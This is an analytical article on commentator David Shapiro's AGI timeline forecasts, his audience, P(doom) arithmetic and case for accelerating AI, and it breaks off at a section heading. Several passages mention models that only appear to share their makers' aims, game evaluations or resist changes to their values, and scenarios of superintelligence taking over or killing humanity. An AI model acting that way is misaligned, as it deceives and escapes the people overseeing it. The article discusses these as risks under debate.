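# David Shapiro's AGI timeline predictions, online audience, and critics

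## Shapiro's work and his online audience

David Shapiro is an American commentator on artificial intelligence (AI) and a former IT automation engineer. He publishes videos on YouTube, a newsletter on Substack and posts on X, mostly about how soon machines will match people at mental work and how that will affect jobs. In 2023 he predicted that machines would reach that point by about September 2024. He kept making forecasts after the date passed, and his critics accuse him of hype.

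### From IT automation to full-time commentary

In a short biography reproduced by the blog beSpacific, Shapiro wrote that he had tinkered with AI on and off since 2009 and had run large-scale IT infrastructure and automation for a living. He said he quit that job in early 2023 to work on AI full time. He also said he was building an AI startup, but gave no details.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 317*, a 2025 podcast interview, Shapiro recalls deciding that AI was the future because of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. He also decided to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He believed at the time that AI would kill everyone unless enough capable people worked on preventing it, a belief he now calls naive. So he began fine-tuning GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3, training the finished models further on chosen examples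 to shape their behaviour.

Shapiro self-published three books from this work, all on cognitive architectures, which are programs that wrap a language model in memory, goals and repeated steps of reasoning so that it can do more than generate text. He told OpenAI's developer community on 5 August 2021 that the first was out, posting under his forum name in *Coming Soon* (daveshapautomator, 2021). The second was about control. In *Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*, Shapiro argued that if machines become cleverer than people, controlling them by force will fail, and the only safe machine is one that needs no control: "The best dog is the one who needs no leash." He proposed giving the machine three standing goals in plain English, which were to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. In the third book, he set out principles for machines that examine their own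 decisions.

He gave the books away on GitHub and sold them as paperbacks. They are decent evidence that he was building things with language models more than a year before ChatGPT made such models famous. They are weaker evidence of his standing in research, because he published them himself, without outside review.

### What he means by AGI, and why the date depends on it

Shapiro uses three terms throughout his work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. People disagree on the details of these definitions, which can change a predicted date by years.

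In Shapiro's own work, the date of AGI's arrival depends on how the term is read. The publisher's blurb for his first book, *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, opens with "Artificial General Intelligence has arrived" and advertises the book as presenting the design of the first functional AGI. On that loose reading, a system counts as AGI if its design lets it attempt any task that someone can put into words, however badly it performs, and AGI arrived in 2021. In November 2025, Shapiro proposed to settle the argument with a stricter, formal condition, M ⊃ H, which requires the set of things machines can do (M) to contain everything humans can do (H) and more, according to a machine-written summary of the essay in Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a third-party index of his newsletter. The language models of 2021 fail this condition because they could not reliably multiply two four-digit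 numbers, and in late 2025 Shapiro was still writing about the superset as something machines were on their way to. The two readings therefore put AGI's arrival at least four years apart, without any disagreement about what a particular machine could do.

His forecast of September 2024 falls inside that gap, which is why one person can call it a hit and another a miss.

In January 2025, Shapiro defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) by its effects, saying it exists once human intelligence no longer limits any scientific or economic activity. A model could beat every expert on every exam and still fail this test if some laboratory or firm had to wait for a person to think. By October 2025, he was calling AGI a useless term for business and advising leaders to watch what the models can do and how fast they improve.

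### The audience

By his own count, Shapiro had more than 170,000 YouTube subscribers in April 2025. Most of his videos run from 15 minutes to a little over 30. In July 2025 he wrote in *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps* that his most popular video was "Post AGI Economics", from November 2023, which grew out of a talk at Clemson University and the questions students asked there. The video is about the economy after AGI, and its title presupposes that AGI will arrive. He advised readers not to bother with it because it was so out of date.

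Personal Learnings lists 297 issues of Shapiro's newsletter up to early June 2026. *David Shapiro’s Substack*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, gives 306 issues and "hundreds of paid subscribers" at about the same time. Even 999 paid subscribers would equal only about 0.6% of his YouTube following a year earlier. Timelines make up less of the newsletter than his reputation might suggest. Personal Learnings selects 153 issues as worth keeping and roughly sorts them by theme, with 18 under AGI and ASI timelines, 22 under AI safety and 33 under his economic programme.

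Some issues of Shapiro's newsletter get many more likes than others. "You're not ready for how AI will refactor society", an essay published on 1 May 2026, had 310 likes after 24 days, while the four other recent issues listed by Reletter had between 19 and 61. Shapiro's *Post-Labor Economics* page shows 388 likes for the essay.

Besides his videos and newsletter, Shapiro built a paid community on Skool, the New Era Pathfinders, which offers AI skills, people skills and companionship to those worried about their place in what he calls the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He is also a fairly regular podcast guest. Metacast's *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro* (2025) lists a 43-minute conversation on the London Futurists podcast that January, some months before the Rutt interview.

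### The complaint about his readers

In March 2025 Shapiro complained publicly that a gloomy article of his had drawn 200 likes and almost 14,000 views, while his best piece on post-labor economics, his plan for an economy in which machines do most of the work, had drawn 56 likes and 7,500 views. He published the newsletter version on 26 March as "If you're angry and scared it's your own fault". According to the summary in Personal Learnings, he presented the gloomy posts as a deliberate experiment and said the outcome proved negativity bias, the tendency to attend to bad news over good, and poor media literacy among his readers. He added that "doomers", his dismissive name for people who think advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe, benefit from the same bias.

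The gloomy article drew nearly twice as many views as the economics article, and about 1.4% of its views led to a like, compared with 0.7% for the economics article. The headline was therefore probably not the only reason the gloomy article did better, though Shapiro did not draw this conclusion himself.

Shapiro lives off subscriptions and a paid community, which gives him an obvious incentive to write about dread. An hour spent on dread brings in about twice as many readers as an hour spent on policy, and some of those readers will pay. He deserves credit for publishing numbers that most commentators keep to themselves, but being aware of the incentive doesn't remove it. In the subtitle of his most-liked essay of 2026, published on 1 May, he promises that the truth is "actually darker. Much darker."

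The comparison covers only two articles, and Shapiro chose both. They differed in subject and title as well as in mood, and a single share from a large account could account for the whole difference in views. The pattern is less clear in a wider sample. The twelve posts that Shapiro published between 19 June and 1 August 2025 had from 9 to 61 likes when his archive page listed them. The hopeful overview of his economic programme had the most, while an essay on the dread of becoming a "useless eater" had 23, which is about the middle. The following winter, two bleak essays, on technofeudalism and on the end of labor as a catastrophe for democracy, got 37 and 24. Gloomy posts seem able to become his biggest hits, but not reliably. Scolding also did well. By April 2025, Shapiro's complaint had 105 likes on his *Epistemic Tribes* page, more than any of the eleven other posts there and nearly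 double the number for the article whose neglect had provoked it.

The comparison also does not show whether forecasting a short timeline in itself attracts readers, because it contrasts gloom with economics rather than near dates with distant ones.

### Quitting AI and coming back

Shapiro posted a four-minute video called "I'm quitting AI" on 4 October 2024, according to Video Highlight's *David Shapiro*, a partial listing of his channel. Eight days earlier, by the same listing, he had posted a video arguing that all the evidence pointed to an intelligence explosion. The month he had named for AGI had just ended when he announced he was quitting, but nothing in the available summary of the announcement connects the two.

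That summary is machine-written, so his reasons are known only in outline. Shapiro said in *I'm quitting AI* that AI had come to feel pointless to him and no longer matched what he cared about. He wanted to write, and to put that ahead of money and stability. He had already announced the release of his novel, *Heavy Silver*, on 28 September in the newsletter issue *Post-AGI Economics II*. He also trusted humanity to solve the remaining problems, since many capable people were already working on them. He considered deleting the channel but said he would stay on YouTube with a second channel about writing.

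A year later, he was more critical of the AI safety field, telling Rutt that it had filled up with people who had no education or experience in AI. But he repeated the other part of his reason for leaving, that universities, governments and the leading AI companies now took AI safety seriously enough that he had nothing to add.

Shapiro kept publishing his newsletter after the announcement. Personal Learnings lists essays on "epistemic tribes" (groups that form around a shared account of what is true) on 9 and 27 October. On 31 October, 27 days after the announcement, he published the "Nebula Protocol", a long design for establishing trust in an economy of AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf). This was clearly AI content. On 7 November he described an experiment in which he asked Claude and ChatGPT to meditate. He published "A Post-Labor Economics Manifesto" as a newsletter on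 9 November and as a video the next day.

The exact date of his return cannot be established because he seems not to have announced it and both indexes are selective. Video Highlight covers 22 of 87 videos, and Personal Learnings describes about half the issues. The latest plausible dates are the end of October 2024 for the newsletter and 10 November for the channel. He had clearly returned by January 2025, when Video Highlight lists "Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) is imminent" on the 19th and "Why Every Phone Will Have AGI by 2026" ten days later.

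Shapiro left because he wanted to spend his time on other things, not because he had changed his mind about how fast AI was moving. When he came back, his predicted dates for AGI were as near as before, but his main subject had changed.

### Post-labor economics and Labor Zero

Shapiro had been exploring that subject since the Clemson talk, but he told Rutt that he settled on it as his next big project only in 2025. In *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, he argues that once a machine is better, faster, cheaper and safer than a person at some task, paying the person stops making economic sense. He expects machines to reach that point eventually for every economically valuable task. Firms that cut their wage bills this way also cut their customers' incomes, so prices and demand fall together. Shapiro called this the "economic agency paradox" in *What do I mean when I say "Post-Labor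 Economics" anyways?*, and in 2024 he looked to blockchain-based ownership for a solution. He later made the broader proposal that households live mainly on income from capital, through sovereign wealth funds, employee ownership and grants of capital to each citizen, with cash transfers only as a floor. On 30 December 2025 he turned the programme into a movement, Labor Zero, which aims to abolish the need for human labor. A charter followed in 2026, and he set out its twelve objectives and twelve values in *My movement is taking shape*. One objective is to replace the strike with a legal and technical power to halt dangerous automated systems, on the reasoning that workers whom nobody needs can no longer bargain by walking out.

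The firmest count of people willing to pay for Shapiro's work comes from his Kickstarter campaign for the movement's book, *Labor/Zero*, which ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 with a goal of $8,000. With 15 days to go, PledgeBox's *Labor/Zero* page showed $38,172 from 989 backers, an average of about $39 each. He has since finished the manuscript, but released the charter first because he expects publication to take years and thinks automation will advance in the meantime.

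## Shapiro's case that AGI was near and then that it had arrived

### The forecast of 2023

The best record of the forecast from 2023 is second-hand. Dylan Curious (2023), in the AI newsletter *Experts Predict AI Singularity Months Away!*, reported in one sentence that Shapiro, drawing on a Morgan Stanley report, saw AGI as possible within 18 months. That fits the September 2024 date if he made the forecast around March 2023, but the newsletter gives no month, so the match is plausible but unconfirmed.

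A video title from the following year supports it. podm8's *Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*, a podcast that reposts Shapiro's videos, has an episode headed "AGI in 7 Months!" The repost dates from April 2025, but its title also mentions Sora, the video generator that OpenAI unveiled in February 2024, so the original probably dates from about then. Seven months later would be September 2024. Shapiro confirmed that month in a video from 18 April 2025, telling viewers, "I have long held like AGI September 2024," according to an automatic transcript that the GitHub user gwpl posted in *Extending Cognitive Horizon Concept*.

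Neither the newsletter nor the title gives a probability or defines AGI. "Possible within 18 months" is a much weaker claim than "September 2024", because AGI failing to arrive in 18 months wouldn't prove that it had been impossible. Even the weaker claim was bold in 2023. In the same newsletter, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AGI in two to three years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it in ten to twenty.

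The blurb for Shapiro's 2021 book had already announced AGI in the loosest sense, so he must have meant something stricter when he forecast it in 2023. How much stricter is unclear.

### Eleven days in September

By July 2024 Shapiro was talking about slowing progress and had pushed back his forecast of large job losses from 2025–2026 to 2027–2030. The later forecast did not necessarily mean that he expected AGI later. In a June essay, according to the summary in Personal Learnings, he had argued that AI would transform sectors quickly where thinking is the bottleneck and slowly where physics or biology is, so a machine could match people at mental work years before most employers felt the effects. His talk of slowing progress is harder to reconcile with an AGI date two months away.

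On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Shapiro tried it and publicly dismissed it the next day. According to the Personal Learnings summary, he called it a repackaging of three-year-old prompting tricks at about 100 times the cost, and took it as evidence that OpenAI had run out of real breakthroughs.

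He was about half right. Users had been asking models to reason step by step for years, and Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, agreed in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the new models involved major trade-offs in cost and performance. But Willison also explained that OpenAI had trained o1 to reason this way. Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself, and a company can continue it for as long as the results improve.

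Shapiro's own view changed within days. On 15 September he posted a video, presumably about the same model, with "As useful as a GOOD grad student" in its title and the qualification that the model beat people at many tasks but not all. On 17 September he posted a 24-minute video, which Video Highlight lists as "AGI is Almost Here!", on what was left to do and how to prepare. Advancing Technologies' *AGI is almost here* (2024), a technology blog post, described the video as Shapiro "noting that we are just a stones throw away from AGI".

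On 24 September he published "Straight lines on a logarithmic scale", the most quantitative argument of the series, using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. According to Personal Learnings, he pointed out that computing power, cost, data and electricity were each doubling in less than a year, and concluded that progress was exponential, with no diminishing returns and an intelligence explosion ahead. The title refers to how a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

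All four quantities are inputs, and rising cost just means more money spent. Whether intelligence also grows exponentially depends on how much ability each doubling of computing power adds. If each doubling adds a fixed amount, then *A = k · log₂ C*, and substituting the growth formula gives *A = k · log₂ C₀ + (k/d) · t*, so ability grows linearly while budgets grow exponentially. That would still be fast and could still reach AGI, but an explosion would require the machines' output to feed back into the research that improves them, which the Epoch figures don't measure. Shapiro sensibly cautioned that money, energy, materials and the time experiments take often limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does.

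In eleven days, Shapiro had gone from writing about a company without ideas to writing about an intelligence explosion. Neither essay said AGI had arrived, and other optimists weren't saying so either. Alan Thompson, a consultant who publishes a running percentage of progress towards AGI, told subscribers to *The Memo* that it stood at 81% on 1 October (Thompson, 2024).

### From "almost here" to "already here"

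Seven weeks after September 2024 ended, Shapiro said that AGI had been reached after all. In *AI and the End of Jobs* (Shapiro, 2024), a 19 November interview that survives in outline in an online library, he argues that AI is already AGI "in a functional sense". He cites the models' flexibility and signs of self-awareness in the experiments where he had asked Claude and ChatGPT to meditate. He considers the lack of persistent memory a fault but expects a solution.

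The argument from flexibility is serious, but the meditation experiments add little to it. Shapiro found it meaningful that the two chatbots gave similar four-layer descriptions of their own awareness. But both had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including a good deal about meditation, so they would probably have agreed whether or not they had any awareness to describe.

Shapiro was not alone in saying that AGI had arrived. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), a blog post from 9 December, quotes Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI as saying that the company had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this clearer. Kazemi at least explained that he meant "better than most humans at most tasks", not better than any human at any task. Someone can check that claim by listing the tasks.

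OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, later that month. On 30 December Shapiro wrote that the mood had shifted and that many people now accepted "that AGI is here (or imminent) while others move the goalposts". He wrote of o3 as released, but the public could not use it until April. At that point people had only its test results, which were striking. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Mike Knoop, co-founder of a prize for solving unfamiliar puzzles, who called o3 "really special" and thought everyone would have to revise their intuitions about AI. The post also quotes a prediction that the price would fall and a claim that the important news was a method for turning extra computation while answering into better results on a very large scale. Shapiro had dismissed this method in September as old and overpriced.

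People still accuse sceptics of AGI claims of moving the goalposts, and the charge has some force. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* sides partly with Huang, arguing that several of the ten abilities Marcus demands in a bet look more like superintelligence. But Shapiro moved the goalposts closer when he called AGI "almost here" on 17 September and "here, functionally" on 19 November, with no major change in the models he could use.

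In February 2025 Shapiro went further and said that every AI prediction had been too conservative, including his own. Video Highlight's *The Acceleration Is Still Accelerating*, a machine summary of the video, gives his reasons. Models could now produce useful training data from noisy material, reasoning models could handle problems unlike those they had trained on, and researchers were using the models to speed up their own work. These are decent reasons to expect faster progress, but they don't fit his AGI date of September 2024. That date would be too conservative only if AGI had arrived before then, and in the same video he says current methods may yet carry us through AGI. Perhaps he had other predictions in mind, such as test scores, but the summary does not list them.

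His most careful statement came in the April 2025 video, after about two days with the released o3. He said that "the reasoning models are the proto AGI", but that there was still a lot they couldn't do and that they could only handle fairly short tasks on their own. He also spoke of AGI in the future tense, saying people were starting to get a picture of what it "actually will look and feel like". In the interview five months earlier, he had said AGI had already arrived.

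If AGI begins with the reasoning models, as "proto AGI" implies, then it began with o1-preview, which was released on 12 September 2024, within the month Shapiro had named. He seems not to have noticed that this is the best evidence for his forecast, and he spent the day after its release arguing that the model was nothing new.

### Does a mind need memory, autonomy or a body?

Shapiro's defence is strongest when it grants that the models had gaps but denies that they were gaps in intelligence. On this view, "general" refers to the range of subjects a model can handle. In the April video, he describes using o3 for philosophy, literature and economics, and says it could also write code and search the web. No one had to rebuild it for each subject, whereas older software that beat people at one task, such as chess, could do only that task.

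He had set out the rest of the argument in an essay of 15 March 2025. According to the summary in Personal Learnings, he said that people dismiss AI because it lacks autonomy and cannot move about, but that these are weak signs of general intelligence compared with abstract reasoning, planning and tool use. He added that companies had deliberately tamed their chatbots to avoid alarming users, so the chatbots' lack of initiative was partly a design decision. Similarly, a paralysed physicist is still a physicist, and a patient who can no longer form new memories may still reason perfectly well about whatever is in front of them.

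The point about bodies seems right, because AGI here concerns intellectual tasks, and drafting a contract doesn't require a body. The point about memory is harder to accept. The patient with amnesia is intelligent but would lose most office jobs within a week, because the work depends on remembering what a client said on Monday and improving with practice. If AGI means doing most of the intellectual tasks that people do, a system that starts afresh each time falls short, however well it reasons. Shapiro supplied part of the counterargument himself on 1 January 2025, when he estimated that a child learns language from millions to billions of times less data than Meta's Llama 3 model. He meant this as proof of how much room for improvement remained, but it also suggests that the models lacked the ability to learn a lot from a little, which is close to the centre of intelligence.

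Shapiro's defence is inconsistent about autonomy. He counts planning as a strong sign of intelligence and autonomy as a weak one, but completing a long task alone is mostly planning, along with noticing mistakes and recovering from them. The research organisation METR measures this ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At the 80% rate, the horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If autonomy had been missing only because companies held it back, agents built to work alone should have shown it as soon as someone let them. Instead it grew as the models improved, as an ability would. The doubling still helps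 Shapiro's case, because it shows how quickly a gap he called unimportant was closing.

His March essay also relied on a finding by the psychologist David Dunning that less able people cannot recognise greater ability than their own. This may explain some of the dismissals, but it is useless as an argument because it lets him count every disagreement as evidence that he is right.

### "AGI" as a meaningless word

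On 23 October 2025 he made a different argument in reply to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had said that AGI was at least a decade away and that AI agents fell short of the industry's expectations. In *Expectations vs Reality*, Shapiro (2025) argued that Karpathy had the expectations backwards. He said that frontier researchers are disappointed because AI hasn't cured cancer, while most large organisations expect far too little because they judge AI by what they saw two years ago or by a cautious memo from the legal department. He added that a few employees use the tools all day, but most have tried Microsoft's Copilot once to help with an email.

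Shapiro argued that people hold back companies' adoption of AI. Staff are tired of new software in companies that may already run a thousand applications, and they wait for legal, personnel and security departments to approve AI. A manager can't learn about any of these obstacles from a date for AGI. He called the term "utterly meaningless" for business, military and government purposes, because everyone imagines AGI differently and reacts to what they imagine much as people react to a god. He advised watching capability and its rate of improvement instead, and said it didn't matter whether AGI was a decade away.

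This is good advice for a company. A firm deciding whether to automate its invoices needs to know the system's error rate on invoices. A system can be worth buying long before it is general, and a general system can still be too expensive. Shapiro's case is weaker if he means that "AGI" is too vague to use in a forecast, because someone can set a test for a vague word in advance, as Kazemi nearly did.

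He also kept using the term. Five weeks earlier, he had invoked the Confucian "rectification of names" to argue that people in AI should agree on their terms. He offered his formal condition, M ⊃ H, five weeks afterwards, and in December he published "What happens when AGI nukes the jobs?"

### Three replies to a missed date

Shapiro has given three different responses since his predicted date for AGI passed. In November 2024 he said that AGI had been reached. In April 2025 he spoke of "proto AGI", which amounts to saying that his forecast was slightly early. In October 2025 he said that the term "AGI" was useless.

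The claim that AGI had been reached holds only under a loose standard, and even then the November interview doesn't establish that it happened by September. Under a strict standard, the claim fails by a wide margin. Two years after Shapiro's September date, Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He was judging by things an adult can do, such as laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. GPT-5.6 had moved some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify for him, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

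Whether Shapiro was only "slightly early" depends on what counts as AGI. If the o3 of April 2025 counts, then AGI took about 25 months from the spring of 2023 instead of the 18 he expected, which was an excellent forecast when Altman was talking of ten to twenty years. But Shapiro himself called o3 only a forerunner. According to a summary in Personal Learnings, his February 2026 essay surveyed forecasts from the leading laboratories that put AGI at about 2028. By those forecasts, the wait would be about five years, more than three times what he had allowed.

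A person can hold two of these positions without contradiction by using a different definition of AGI for each. AGI in Kazemi's sense might have arrived around the end of 2024 while AGI under Shapiro's own formal condition had not, and saying so plainly would be useful to readers. But neither position can be combined with the claim that the term is useless to defend the forecast. If "AGI" had no usable meaning in October 2025, it had none in 2023 either, unless Shapiro had defined it then. A prediction without a meaning can't have been fulfilled or nearly fulfilled, so this defence would excuse the miss only if Shapiro also gave up credit for the forecast.

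Shapiro could have said, without contradicting himself, that he had predicted AGI without defining it well enough and would now predict particular abilities instead. He came close to that in the same February 2026 essay, where he again called the argument over definitions useless and told readers to watch capability, though he still repeated the laboratories' dates for AGI.

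## Shapiro's case for speeding up AI

### The race, first as a danger and then as a plan

In June 2023, when he was forecasting AGI in about fifteen months, Shapiro was warning about the speed of AI development. He described a "terminal race condition", in which the companies and states building AI drop safety work because whoever keeps doing it falls behind. For example, if two laboratories each need six months of testing and one skips it, that laboratory releases first and takes the customers. The other then skips testing too, although both would have preferred that both test. The idea was not new, and *Who's Driving?* (2025), a paper on how rival developers might come to cooperate, lists work on such races by Armstrong and colleagues from 2016.

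Shapiro still held this view on 5 July 2024. According to the summary in Personal Learnings, he wrote that AI itself was fairly easy to align, that the real danger was competition between firms and nations, and that bioweapons were the greatest threat to human survival. On 19 August he published "The Case for Accelerationism", which called for as many hours of AI research per day as possible.

Shapiro still believed in the race but had concluded that nobody could stop it, because China would not pause the growth of its underlying capacity and the United States would not give up its lead. He added that delay harms people, since AI could relieve suffering and help avert climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which damage becomes hard to reverse. In January 2025 he argued that AI's demand for electricity would clean up the grid by creating a huge market for cheap solar power. That works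 only where solar plants rather than gas plants meet the new demand.

Shapiro's reading of the two governments has held up well so far. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. But the rivalry comes partly from companies promoting it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind China.

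An agreement that each side can check is also a known way out of a race like this. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence takes over, proposes international agreements enforced by verifying the hardware. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of reaching the future he hopes for, which includes such agreements. Those odds are poor, but they imply that such agreements are possible, whereas Shapiro called a pause "impossible".

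Shapiro conceded some of this on 6 September 2024. According to the same index, he listed events that would justify a pause, such as a spike in unemployment or AI that designs bioweapons, and suggested treaties and monitoring bodies modelled on the Outer Space Treaty. If China and the United States could keep such a treaty after a bioweapon scare, they could keep it before one. They lack the will, and waiting for a scare to create it would be dangerous.

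In February 2025 he rebuilt the argument from five assumptions: nobody can slow AI down, American dominance is preferable, early release makes AI safer, companies follow profit, and the first mover has an advantage. He concluded that the best strategy for the United States and its companies was to develop aggressively and be radically transparent. He thought Anthropic was wrong to hold models back while lobbying for export controls. By now he saw the "terminal race condition" as a contest over efficiency that he wanted America to win. The first assumption contains most of his conclusion. The call for transparency improves on the 2024 version, because outsiders can find faults in a system they can inspect. But it is hard to reconcile with the wish to stay ahead, because a laboratory loses more of its lead as it publishes more about how its models work.

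### The P(doom) calculation

Two days after the accelerationist essay, Shapiro (2024) lowered his P(doom) from about 30% to 12.70% in *My P(DOOM) is now 12.70%*. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapiro described four "gates", conditions that must all be met for the catastrophe to happen. He polled his followers on each and also gave his own estimates.

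| Gate | Audience polls | Shapiro's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ASI arrives within ten years | 65% | 40% |
| It is agentic (it pursues its own goals, not ours) | 70.25% | 20% |
| People cannot control it | 68.25% | 80% |
| It is hostile to humans | 40.75% | 30% |
| All four | 12.70% | 1.92% |

The last row comes from multiplying down each column:

0.65 × 0.7025 × 0.6825 × 0.4075 ≈ 0.1270

0.40 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.0192

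This gives the probability of all four events only if each number assumes that the earlier gates have already opened. With S for soon, A for agentic, U for uncontrollable, H for hostile and a vertical bar for "given", the rule is:

P(S, A, U, H) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(U | S, A) × P(H | S, A, U)

So the third number should be the chance of losing control of an ASI that came soon and has goals of its own, which is presumably higher than the chance for ASI in general. Shapiro applied this rule to his own 80%, which he said held only if ASI develops quickly and is fully agentic, but his description of the polls mentions no such condition. Without it, the chance of all four events could be anywhere from 0% to 40.75%, the smallest of the four averages. The 12.70% figure assumes that the events are independent.

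Multiplying the average answer for each gate can also understate the audience's average belief. Suppose half the audience puts every gate at 90% and the other half puts every gate at 40%. Each gate averages 65%, and multiplying the averages gives about 18%. But the worried half puts the chance of doom at 66% and the calm half at about 3%, so the average belief is 34%. When Shapiro asked his followers directly whether AI would kill everyone, he got 37.5%. He took the gap between that and 12.70% as a sign that fear shrinks when people examine the argument step by step, but his arithmetic could have produced much of the gap without anyone becoming less afraid.

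He admitted to selection bias but thought his audience was far better informed than the public. People who follow a channel about imminent AI probably expect ASI sooner than most, which raises the first number. People who find him too relaxed about the danger may have stopped watching, which would lower the last. Many followers will also have learned some of their views from him. He then said he would peg his own P(doom) to theirs, so the "wisdom of the crowd" partly reflected his own opinion.

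The number in the title is therefore not what he believed. His own inputs gave 1.92%, using the 30% he gave for hostility in the addendum. In the body of the essay he put hostility at about 50%, which would give 3.2%.

More seriously, the hostility gate leaves out indifference. Shapiro reasoned that a machine far cleverer than people would not kill them by accident, so extinction would have to be deliberate. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to cause extinction by default, without any hatred, because it could pursue its goals better without people in the way. Shapiro accepted much the same point in April 2025, when he wrote that an AI merely indifferent to humans would probably kill them too, and asked how people treat ants. If indifference is enough, the fourth number must rise, and the total moves towards the product of the first three, which is 31% for the audience and 6.4% for Shapiro.

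By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher from leading researchers, so 12.7% is ordinary and 1.92% is low. The comparison is loose because, as *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns, people use different definitions, conditions and time spans. Shapiro's sum also leaves out any ASI that arrives after 2034. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, so the two decimal places mean little.

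The case for speed depends heavily on which of Shapiro's two numbers is right, the 12.7% he announced or the 1.92% he believed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs the benefits of going faster. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* sets out that reasoning and opposes it. The comparison can also be made counting only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. That is about a seventeenth of the risk if it starts at 12.7%, but about two fifths if it starts at 1.92%, which is a large reduction for one year to bring. Shapiro's accelerationism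 therefore makes sense if the risk is 1.92%, and much less sense if it is 12.7%.

### Can buyers breed a safe machine?

His low estimate for agency came from a theory about who shapes AI. According to Personal Learnings, he argued in September 2024 that ASI would not appear suddenly in a laboratory. Consumers, businesses, regulators, armies and scientists would each reject systems that did not suit them, generation after generation. An army, for example, wants reliable weapons with a kill switch. By February 2026 he was comparing the process to the domestication of wolves. He said buyers select for models that are useful, cheap, fast and eager to be used, and concluded that the problem of control would never arise.

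Part of this is surely right, since a company whose assistant insults people or deletes their files will lose customers and fix the fault. But buyers can only judge the behavior they see. A model that behaves well because it shares its users' aims will sell as well as one that behaves well because it expects to be checked, and the two will differ only when the checking stops. Shapiro himself, in January 2026, named deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its makers' aims, and the gaming of evaluations as the credible risks once AI improves itself. Customer complaints can also hardly shape agents that never deal with customers, and two weeks later he wrote that most AI agents would never meet a human and so would need built-in values.

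He has also relied on a very different argument for safety. When the Center for AI Safety reported that larger models develop coherent values and resist attempts to change them, he welcomed the finding and argued that coherence leads towards values that are good for everyone. However, a machine that resists changes to its values would be hard to domesticate.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responds to "AI as Normal Technology", an article whose optimism is similar to Shapiro's. It disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment and that society can set aside some risks as "speculative". Shapiro's dispute with the group is about the same two points.

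### The attack on AI 2027

In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, Shapiro argued that *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relied on three bad premises: that fast AI is automatically dangerous, that alignment is difficult or impossible, and that anyone can predict the character of technology that doesn't exist. He acknowledged that its authors never state the first two. He said they had only thought experiments and no data, and he called the result science fiction. He also said that the six-month pause requested in March 2023 never happened and that nothing bad followed.

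Shapiro's demand for evidence is fair, and he is right that warnings of doom bring fame, which he says he experienced himself. But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Two quiet years are also weak evidence about machines far more capable than any that existed in those years. To support his claim that alignment is easy, he cited published safety research, the answers Claude and ChatGPT give when asked whether they care about human life, and his own experiments. He found in those experiments that he could give a model any values he wanted, but someone with worse values could do the same. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* describes the evidence more accurately in saying that nobody knows how far the methods that work on today's language models will carry over to much more capable systems.

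Shapiro's objection to scenarios that aren't based on data would also rule out his own reassurances, since nobody has data on the arrival of superintelligence. Within a week, he had broken this rule himself by publishing both a novella in which a benevolent ASI gradually drifts into killing humanity and an essay on how ASI could take over the government by 2027 and improve it.

A scenario is useful when it is specific enough for someone to find the step that fails. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, did this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), arguing that real-time sequencing of viruses would probably expose a quietly spreading bioweapon before it reached the whole world, and that a civilisation close to building nanobots could deploy such defences quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) goes through the scenario section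 by section and proposes alternatives, with slightly slower progress and worse information security. These replies are more informative than Shapiro's because they describe what would happen instead. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that most people are underreacting to AI, so even an imperfect scenario may move them in the right direction.

### The dangers he kept

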